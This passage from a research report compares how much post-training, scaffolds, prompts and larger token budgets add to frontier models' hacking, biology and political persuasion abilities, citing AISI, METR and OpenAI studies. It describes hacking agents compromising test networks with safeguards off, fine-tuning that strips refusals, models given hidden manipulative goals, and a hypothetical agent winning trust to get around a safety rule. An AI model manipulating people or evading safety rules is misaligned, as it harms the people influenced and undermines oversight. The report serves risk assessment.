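AISI and Irregular tested released models from different periods, not one family trained with different amounts of compute, so b, the gain from extra training compute, is unknown. If each doubling of the token budget adds 5.4 points (c), a tenfold budget would add 18 points. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from that larger budget would be 8 if ten times as much training compute adds 20 points, but 63 if it adds 10.

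The extra tokens were cheap for an attacker. At the 50-million-token limit, an average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. AISI found that the cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes) fell at first as the budget grew, then rose once most of the extra spending went to attempts that had already gone wrong.

AISI had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely and could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. It also doubted that the result extends to all software tasks, partly because of evidence from METR. In METR's test with Opus 4.5, quadrupling the token budget barely changed the time horizon, which supports that doubt. But METR started from an already large budget of 8 million tokens and tested only one model in one scaffold at the higher limit.

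### What $36 bought

Large gains are also possible on a small budget. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) estimated how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with 8 hours on a single advanced chip, for less than $36. The agent used a freely available programming model with 32 billion parameters and could not get help from a stronger model or from people.

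Wei and colleagues compared five changes to a hacking agent: more attempts, longer attempts, prompts that the model revised after each failure, fine-tuning on the agent's own successes, and a scaffold that the model redesigned. The 36 test tasks came from a hacking competition for high-school students. The original agent solved 58% of them in a single attempt. Revised prompts worked best, ahead of more attempts, and raised the success rate to above 81% within the budget, a relative gain of more than 40%.

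Much of the gain comes from comparing the results of several attempts with the result of one. If every task had a 58% chance of success and the attempts were independent, two attempts would solve 82% of tasks, because both would fail only 18% of the time. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so a second attempt helps less than this, but the calculation shows how easily repetition can produce a 40% gain. The other methods improved the agent itself. For example, fine-tuning it on just 33 successful attempts raised its scores on new tasks.

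Repeated attempts are useful in hacking because success is usually obvious, so an attacker doesn't need a judge to choose the best result. But Wei and colleagues point out that many live systems react to failures, for instance by locking an account. An attacker may then have only one chance, which rules out most of the gains that take little compute. The 40% figure applies to targets that an attacker can copy or reset.

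### The trend in hacking

Time horizons for hacking have grown at about the same rate as those for software. In its earlier trends report, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted.

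These horizons require a model to succeed 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual one. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. Using METR's results at the same standard, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months for largely software tasks, at a 50% success rate, in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

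The hacking trend leaves out most of the gain from large budgets. AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task and used a simple scaffold so that results from different years would be comparable. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours. It did so on all six when the limit was removed. Mythos Preview solved all six within the limit, so these tasks can't be used to measure how much a larger budget would help it.

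The estimate is also uncertain because there are only six such long tasks, and the longest takes 12 hours. Dropping any one of the earlier models changes the doubling time only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent must complete a long series of steps. On one with 32 steps, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected scores to keep rising beyond that. A later version of Mythos Preview completed this range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. The later version probably improved because of further post-training, though AISI's results don't isolate the cause.

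AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models worked without human help and with their safeguards off. The range had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

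Once two models succeed every time, their scores can't show which is better. METR (2026) suggests comparing how much each agent has to spend to reach the same score. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports these figures for Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, about 2.6 times as much. GPT-5.6 Sol can't be compared this way because it never succeeded.

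According to Constantin, the two models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. If models can make the tools they lack, a scaffold's ready-made tools should matter less. But AISI compared finished models, so we can't tell from its results how much of the improvement came from pre-training, reasoning training or longer runs.

### Tools in biology

In biology, tools have helped agents most with finding information. AISI tested models on designing plasmids, small rings of DNA that researchers use in genetic engineering. Agents with web search and biology software had to identify the right DNA sequences, retrieve them from online databases, and assemble them in the correct order in a text file.

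The easier version of AISI's retrieval task told the agent which database entries to retrieve, while the harder version required it to work out what it needed and where to find it. Successive models improved until they could retrieve sequences from general instructions alone. They still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

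This shows progress among models that all had tools. It doesn't measure what the tools added, and a comparison with models without tools would have the same problem as the comparison for Toolformer's calendar tool.

Models did much better when they only had to write an answer. People with PhDs scored 38% on AISI's set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. The best models have beaten this by up to 60%, which would mean a score of about 61%. They also gave better advice than experts on experiments that had gone wrong. Models therefore seem to struggle with plasmid design more because they have to carry out a long series of steps correctly than because they lack knowledge of biology.

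In one AISI study, non-experts who used advanced models to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with non-experts who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This suggests that models offer more than web search does. But the study measured how much a model helps a person, not how much a tool helps a model.

### Hacking and biology side by side

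OpenAI has made the most direct comparison between hacking and biology. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in each field before OpenAI released it for anyone to download. They assumed a technically skilled attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing, and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. Both versions came from the same model, so differences between starting models don't affect the comparison.

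The biology version improved substantially on many tests. On one set of long written questions, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version scored above the expert baseline of 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned versions scored about the same as OpenAI's o3 on average.

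The hacking version improved only slightly on professional-level competition tasks, and the change was within the margin of error. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on another model's successful attempts and letting the model choose among several possible next actions. Neither added more than four points.

Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and from web browsing, so it does not show that post-training adds more capability in biology than in hacking. A model that refuses to answer scores zero whatever its size, even if it could have answered correctly, so the rise from zero mainly reflects the end of refusals. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score on them.

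Browsing also helped less in hacking. Even after fine-tuning, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools, ignoring hints or giving up too early, rather than from gaps in security knowledge. More training on hacking tasks did little to fix these problems, which did not surprise Wallace and colleagues because the model had already been trained extensively as a general agent.

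The baseline for both versions therefore included a lot of post-training. The study measures what one more round adds, and leaves out the gain from reasoning training. In METR's experiment with GPT-4, the developer's own fine-tuning similarly added a lot, and what came afterwards added little. METR had suspected that dangerous abilities might have more room for improvement, because developers had not yet trained for them. The small gain in hacking is evidence against that, at least for this model.

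Wallace and colleagues' results differ from the Princeton study's because their baseline already included the repeated attempts that produced much of the Princeton gain. They scored the hacking competitions by whether the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, both before and after fine-tuning. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level tasks. The Princeton study also used an older model and much easier tasks.

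More inference compute did not help in biology either when Wallace and colleagues tried majority voting on multiple-choice questions. Voting can correct random slips, but not a mistake the model makes most of the time. It also gives the model no new information, unlike a longer run in which an agent keeps testing its ideas.

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI judged that neither version reached its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, so the company had an interest in finding small gains. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, and that other researchers have improved hacking agents with scaffolds that divide the work among several copies of a model. The study may therefore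 understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Comparing the three domains

The table groups the results by enhancement. A dash means that none of these studies measured the gain.

| Enhancement | Software | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better scaffold | Almost 40% at its peak in late 2024, no clear gain in 2026 | At most 4 points from choosing among actions | — |
| Web browsing | — | Little | Part of a substantial gain |
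| More tokens in one attempt | Barely any from 8 to 32 million | 8% of tasks solved only between 10 and 50 million | — |
| Several attempts or votes | — | Over 40%, together with revised prompts | None from majority voting |
| Extra fine-tuning of a finished model | — | Slight, within the margin of error | Substantial, but mostly from removing refusals and from browsing |

METR measured a 26-point gain from OpenAI's fine-tuning on tasks that mixed programming with general questions and included only two hacking tasks, so the gain can't be assigned to a single capability.

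The best-supported difference is between hacking and biology in OpenAI's study, which used the same starting model for both. Web browsing helped in biology but did little in hacking, which makes sense if biology tests depend more on published facts. The difference in total gain is much weaker evidence because refusals affected only one of the two domains.

The apparent difference in how much extra tokens help in software and hacking comes from comparing results across different models, scaffolds and measures. METR reported a time horizon, while AISI reported success rates and newly solved tasks. The similar doubling times don't show that enhancements help equally in both fields, because those trends combine the effects of pre-training, reasoning training and everything else that changed between models.

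The evidence is weakest for biology. Its tests are mostly written questions, where a scaffold can't help much, and AISI's plasmid results have no baseline without tools. None of these studies shows how an agent's score on a long biology task changes as its token budget rises from 1 million to 50 million. Extra tokens might help agents put sequences in the right order, as they help hacking agents recover from failed attempts, or the agents might keep making the same mistake.

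## How much do post-training and prompting add to persuasion?

In political persuasion, the two best-measured enhancements each change opinions about as much as a 20- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Each adds only about 2.3 percentage points, but the compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) are large because ten times the compute adds less than 2 points. Studies from 2026 disagree about which enhancements work, and almost nobody has measured what post-training adds to manipulation that lasts for weeks.

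### The largest study

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards. The effect was 9.4 points in a typical condition.

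GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were much more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message, by 2.94 and 3.60 points respectively. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

To isolate the effect of training compute, the researchers fine-tuned open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, so that the models differed in size but not in post-training. They also tested models as their developers had released them, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. In both groups, a curve described the relationship between persuasion and the logarithm of compute no better than a straight line did.

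| Models | Points added by tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with the same fine-tuning | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own models | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Among models post-trained by their developers, persuasiveness did not detectably increase with training compute. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points, compared with 10.51 for GPT-4.5 and 9.05 for Grok 3, although those two models used an estimated 5.5 and 12 times as much compute. Developers use different post-training methods, which could hide the effect of compute, so this result doesn't show that compute stops helping in the largest models.

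### What each enhancement added

Hackenburg and colleagues tested two kinds of post-training designed for persuasion. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other method used a reward model and worked like this:

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each exchange would change a person's opinion.
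2. At every turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies.
3. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

The reward model added 2.32 points to open models, and supervised fine-tuning added 0.26, which could be due to chance. The reward model added an average of only 0.63 points to models already post-trained by their developers. For these models, the effect was −0.08 points with 12 candidate replies and 0.80 in a later experiment with 20. The researchers suspect that developers' post-training makes a model's replies more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

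They also compared eight prompts. The most effective, an instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence, raised persuasion by 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on moral values or on listening first did worse than the basic instruction. Personalisation, which gave the model information about the participant's views or background, added 0.43 points.

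The largest difference was between two versions of GPT-4o, with the March 2025 version 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two as the same size and attribute the difference to OpenAI's own post-training, though outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed.

### Converting points to compute

Hackenburg and colleagues did not calculate CEGs, so the values below are calculated from their results using the log-linear formula, 10^(d/b). For the reward model on open models, the CEG is 10^(2.32/1.83), or about 18.5.

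| Enhancement | Gain in points (d) | Returns to scale (b) | CEG | Range of CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 1.83 | 18.5 | 11 to 43 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | 0.26 | 1.83 | 1.4 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Reward model, developers' models | 0.63 | 1.59 | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.9 |
| Information prompt | 2.29 | 1.59 | 28 | 12 to 140 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 1.59 | 1.9 | 1.6 to 2.5 |
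| Newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 1.59 | 160 | 44 to 1,900 |

The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the returns to scale, not the uncertainty in the gains. Supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to have a precise CEG above 1, even though its gain was not statistically significant. The value for GPT-4o compares two versions of the model, so it doesn't measure the total gain from OpenAI's post-training.

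A direct comparison gives a similar result for the reward model. The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching or beating the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o used an estimated 50 times as much training compute as Llama 3.1 8B, and the formula gives about 44 times for a gain of 3 points. The agreement is partly luck, because GPT-4o belongs to another model family and had a different kind of post-training.

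The CEG for developers' models depends almost entirely on the returns to scale used in the formula. The table uses the figure for all models, which gives a CEG of 2.5 for a gain of 0.63 points. With the developers' own figure of 0.32, the same gain has a CEG of about 90. If the true returns for developers' models are zero, the CEG is infinite. For the two versions of GPT-4o, the figure of 0.32 would give a CEG of nearly 90 billion.

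The value of 2.5 is more believable because the developers' figure mixes the effect of compute with differences in post-training. The cleanest estimate of the returns, 1.83, gives a similar CEG of 2.2. However, the largest model behind that estimate, Llama 3 405B, used less than a tenth of Grok 3's estimated training compute, so applying the estimate to the most advanced models requires extrapolation.

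The drop from 18.5 to about 2.5 resembles the pattern in hacking, where one more round of fine-tuning added little to a model that OpenAI had already trained extensively. The open models had received only light fine-tuning, so the reward model may have given them improvements that developers' models already had.

### What the gains cost

The prompt adds almost no compute, but using the reward model requires generating 12 or 20 candidates for each reply. That takes 12 or 20 times as much compute as generating one, plus the compute to score them.

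For Llama 3.1 8B, scoring the replies probably takes more compute than writing them, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way, but the small system they tested relied on a large commercial model at every turn of the conversation. The reward model also needed tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, which the CEG doesn't include. A small reward model might work nearly as well, but the experiments don't show this.

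The gains also came with a loss of accuracy. The researchers had a model with web search check 466,769 factual claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62% with the information prompt. The reward model lowered accuracy by 2.22 points in open models, and the newer GPT-4o was 12.53 points less accurate than the older one.

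These enhancements differ from more compute in their effect on accuracy. Among open models with the same fine-tuning, larger models were more persuasive and more accurate. If a reward model or a prompt makes a smaller model as persuasive as a larger one, the smaller model may still make many more false claims.

Inaccuracy does not seem to make the models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model told to produce more and more facts may run out of reliable ones.

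### Facts as the mechanism

The number of claims a model makes, which Hackenburg and colleagues call information density, was the best predictor of its persuasiveness. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the information prompt, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion that the experimental conditions produced, and 75% among developers' models.

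The number of claims explains less of the reward model's gain. In open models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the reward model must also have chosen replies that were better in other ways, such as having better arguments or more relevant facts.

A later experiment directly changed the flow of information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who had strong reasons to win, including 56 elite competitive debaters who could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The models, all using the information prompt, beat the debaters by 4.6 points, and by 4.1 points after the debaters had spent about eight hours studying how the AI argued.

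The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' reply length and speed. Without these limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters. That drop is larger than the 3.19-point gain predicted in the earlier study from a hundredfold increase in compute, though the models and issues differed.

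Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies reduced the number of claims, but it also made participants feel less understood and enjoy the conversation less. Their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as far. The experiment therefore shows that long, fast replies cause much of the effect, but it only makes it likely that the facts in them are the reason.

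### Does the information prompt still help?

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information prompt on seven newer models and found no overall gain in persuasion. The 19,145 participants discussed either the US minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. On tuition, the AI models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate.

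The information prompt's effect depended on the model. In the second of two experiments, GPT-5 shifted support by 20.4 points with a plain instruction to persuade and by 11.0 with the information prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted it by 17.4 points with the plain instruction and by 20.3 with the information prompt. If larger models are more persuasive, the information prompt's CEG was below 1 for GPT-5 and may have been above 1 for Claude. The 2025 study had found that the prompt helped OpenAI's models, with the largest benefits in GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o.

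Chen and colleagues also had a model rate the strategies in each conversation. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone contact a state representative, were associated with larger changes of opinion, and GPT-5 used them often under the plain instruction. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change. But a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people who already seem convinced, so these associations don't show which strategy works.

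Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. In the first of two experiments, the information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standardised units, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other prompts. So the information prompt still worked in newer models, at least compared with a random alternative. Chen and colleagues compared it with a plain instruction that let the model choose its own approach, and recent models may be good at choosing an effective one.

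The strategies ranked differently when the outcome was an action. In the second experiment, the information prompt increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, less than any of the seven other strategies. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies increased it by 23.7 points. Across conditions, the effect on people's opinions did not predict the effect on their actions (correlations of 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero). This may be partly because the models changed the opinions of people who had disagreed, but got signatures mostly from people who had already agreed.

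The CEG of about 28 therefore applies to changing stated opinions with models from before mid-2025. The petition study doesn't estimate how signing changes with scale, so its gains can't be converted into equivalent training compute. The prompt that looks best for changing opinions would be a poor choice for a campaign that wants signatures.

### Which kind of fine-tuning works?

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the reverse of the 2025 result on fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in three stages and had 835 people in the US read texts from the different versions, on ten political questions:

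1. They fine-tuned the model on conspiracy websites, because it would otherwise refuse to write persuasively. Its texts changed opinions by 0.103 on the study's scale.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised the change to 0.178, a modest but statistically significant gain.
3. Preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse arguments, raised it only to 0.185, a difference well within chance.

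Different baselines probably explain much of the conflict over supervised fine-tuning. Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that already held ordinary conversations and received persuasive prompts. Dalmiere and colleagues started with a model that had learned to write like a conspiracy website, so fine-tuning could have helped just by teaching it to write an argument.

The third stage also differs from the reward model that worked in 2025. The third stage used pairs from the same collection of arguments as the second stage, so it had little new to learn from. The reward model was trained on tens of thousands of real conversations, and it chose among finished replies without changing the persuading model. Neither study compares the two methods on the same data.

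Dalmiere and colleagues tested only one size of Llama, so their results don't show how persuasiveness changes with scale. The lower-bound method also fails. GPT-4 used about 28 times as much training compute as Llama but changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. Even the Llama version trained only on conspiracy websites had a larger average effect than GPT-4, so beating GPT-4 shows little about the effect of the persuasive training.

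### Reasoning training

Reasoning training has improved mathematics more clearly than any other enhancement, but it has shown no consistent benefit in simulated persuasion. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had ten models try to change another model's vote. The lowest and highest success rates both came from reasoning models, 65.3% for GPT-5.2 and 94.4% for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8. A smaller ByteDance model, which the researchers class as standard rather than reasoning, succeeded 91.7% of the time.

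The four models that Liu and colleagues label as reasoning models averaged 81%, as did the six they label as standard. The labels are questionable because the paper lists Gemini 3 Pro as a standard model but later discusses it as a reasoning model. The models also differ in size, developer and willingness to manipulate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that newer reasoning models are much more persuasive than earlier generations, but that difference could reflect any of the changes between them.

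Even within this work, results depended on the test. In a second test, where models tried to reverse another model's opinion, Doubao had the lowest success rate of the ten models.

### Ability and willingness

Such disagreements are common in automated tests. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same 15 models. In most of them, another model played the person being persuaded. The average agreement between the eight reliable tests was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Among the five most advanced models, agreement was zero.

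More capable models generally did better at rational persuasion, which relies on open argument and evidence. The correlation between general capability and performance was 0.90 in one such test, about zero in a test of obtaining money by deception, and −0.57 in a test of defending false claims. Where more capable models score lower, returns to scale are likely to be negative, and a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is not meaningful.

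Much of this reflects what models are willing to do. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused to defend a false claim, but in 64% of its texts it corrected the claim instead. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Fine-tuning away this reluctance could therefore raise its score a lot without making it more persuasive, much as ending refusals did in OpenAI's biology tests.

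Prompts also change models' willingness to manipulate by different amounts in different situations. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in 13,590 simulated scenarios, with instructions that ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, the instructions affected behaviour more than any other factor tested. In a debate, they had almost no effect, and the difficulty of winning mattered most. The models' rankings also barely correlated across five of the tasks (0.055 on average).

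These simulations measure how often a model tries to manipulate, or whether its attempts work on another model. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on people instead. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Across nine studies, 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India discussed public policy, finance or health and then made decisions, some involving real money.

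Two prompts gave Gemini a hidden goal, and one of them also told it to use specific manipulative techniques. The results differed between topics and countries, and using manipulative techniques more often did not reliably make the model more successful. Counting those techniques therefore can't replace measuring their effect on people, though it would be a much easier way to estimate the gain from a prompt.

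### Weeks instead of minutes

All of these experiments with people measure persuasion in a single sitting, usually with a stranger who is paid to take part. An AI companion that gradually makes someone dependent on it, or an agent that wins a colleague's trust over months to get around a safety rule, would need other abilities, such as remembering what the person has said and waiting for a good moment. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that ordinary persuasion experiments can't show whether a model has inferred what someone believes or has just used stock arguments and new facts.

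Effects from single conversations mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from the comparison with debaters after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the same project, people gave much more of a £1 bonus to charity when AI tried to persuade them than when professional fundraisers did, but after about four and a half months neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Repeated contact might sustain or increase such effects, but these experiments didn't test it.

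Research on longer relationships with AI has only begun. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says attention has shifted from mass-broadcast misleading content to subtler influence, such as flattery and emotional exploitation. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes three controlled trials of three to four weeks. One studied a companionship chatbot, another examined whether people become dependent on models that seek a relationship with them, and the third examined how constant flattery affects people's view of their relationships.

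Measuring a CEG for sustained manipulation would require trials of this kind on models of several sizes, each with and without the same post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues needed tens of thousands of participants to measure differences of 2 or 3 points after nine minutes of conversation. Trials over weeks would cost far more per person, and no ethical experiment could try to produce the most relevant outcomes, such as isolation or giving away savings.

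## Why are the gains larger in some domains than in others?

Post-training probably adds so much in mathematics and software because models already learned most of the skill in pre-training and needed little extra training to use it reliably. Programs can also check answers in those domains, and developers have worked hardest on them, so it is hard to tell how much each advantage contributes. Persuasion, by contrast, has high compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) because extra training compute improves it so little.

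The table lists five explanations and what we would expect to see if each were right.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Low returns to scale inflate the ratio | Some domains have a high CEG but gain few points |
| Programs can check the answers | Gains shrink when a less exact reward replaces the checker |
| The tasks take many dependent steps | Thinking and scaffolds help with long problems, but not with recall or perception |
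| The skill is already latent | The base model sometimes succeeds if it gets enough attempts |
| Developers put in more effort and data | Gains even out when every domain gets the same training |

### Low returns to scale

Thinking adds about as many points to factual recall as a reward model adds to persuasion in open models, but the CEG is about 2 for recall and 18.5 for persuasion.

The difference comes entirely from how much each capability improves with scale. Ten times as much training compute adds about 7.5 points to recall, if developers increase model size and data together, but less than 2 to persuasion.

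The other four explanations concern why an enhancement adds more points in one domain than in another, which low returns to scale can't explain. The experiments below didn't measure returns to scale, so their results are in points rather than equivalent training compute.

### Automatic checking

A program can check a mathematics answer in a fraction of a second, whereas measuring persuasion takes a conversation with a person. If this difference explains why the gains are larger in mathematics than in persuasion, a model should gain much less in mathematics when it trains without such a program.

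*Where and What to Reward?* tests this directly by varying the training prompts and the reward separately. Each version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 5,000 prompts. The reward came either from a program that compared the final answer with the correct one or from a reward model that scored the whole response without access to the correct answer.

| Training prompts | Reward | Competition mathematics | Short programming problems | Conversation |
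|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The first two scores are percentages of problems solved, and the last is how often a judge model preferred the response to a reference response, adjusted for length.

In mathematics, the checker had a modest advantage only on the hardest contest problems, where the model trained with it scored 14.3% and the one trained on chat scored 11.7%. The reward model's gains in conversation kept growing with more chat prompts, but most of the gains in mathematics and programming came within the first 1,000 prompts.

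Answers therefore don't have to be easy to check for a large gain in mathematics, at least in a short training run on a small model. In a longer run, the model might learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which would make an exact checker more valuable. The reward model also learned from a large set of human preferences, so people had already done the laborious judging.

Having answers that are easy to check isn't sufficient for large gains either. A program can easily score answers to factual questions or guesses about where a photo was taken, yet reasoning models gained little on those tasks.

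Some social skills also have an automatic reward. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small models that learned to negotiate through reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching favourable agreements. Persuasion could be rewarded automatically too, by having a second model play the listener and checking whether its stated view changes. But published tests of that kind rank models very differently, so they may not be accurate enough for training on one of them to make a model more persuasive to people.

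### Many steps, or one

Small improvements in per-step accuracy compound over a long task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one wrong step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 67%. On a one-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate by only 3 percentage points.

Longer thinking and scaffolds let a model check its steps and correct mistakes, so they should help most with long problems. They should do little for a task that depends on knowing a fact or seeing a detail.

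Tests with images partly fit this pattern. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared step-by-step answers with direct answers in 14 models without reasoning training. Writing out the steps raised average scores by 6.1 points in mathematics, 4.9 on problems that combine several images and 2.9 in science. It lowered them by 4.8 points in counting objects, 4.6 in locating them and 3.3 on questions that combine a picture with outside knowledge.

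Jin and colleagues also found that as reasoning models write more, they keep revising their verbal reasoning but re-examine the picture less often. A long chain of thought can therefore build on an early mistake about what the picture shows.

Training can improve perception even where extra thinking doesn't. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers to visual problems also improved low-level perception.

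Factual recall fits the pattern less well. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched thinking on and off in three models. They found that thinking helped even with questions that needed only one fact, and that it didn't help more with questions that took several steps.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning was replaced with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model scored 26.2% on one set of questions and 55.4% on another, compared with 20.6% and 45.7% without thinking. The model apparently used the extra computation even though the text meant nothing. Real reasoning helped more, mainly because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer.

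In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of hidden knowledge. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text that preceded it. The best models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't reliably recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking. Across the models tested, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models couldn't recall directly.

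More thinking doesn't always help. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and found that additional thinking did not consistently make their factual answers more accurate. This is compatible with Gekhman and colleagues' results, because they compared some thinking with none. When they tested meaningless text, its benefit on one set of questions peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

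The number of steps a task requires helps explain why some gains are larger than others, but thinking also helps with one-step tasks when the model has knowledge it can't easily recall.

Persuasion may require few steps that depend on earlier ones. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* argues that reasoning about what causes another person's beliefs matters less in more natural persuasion experiments. But small models got better at negotiation when they learned to infer what the other side wanted and anticipate its response. Longer thinking might therefore improve an AI agent's bargaining more than a chatbot's persuasion.

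### Elicitation and creation

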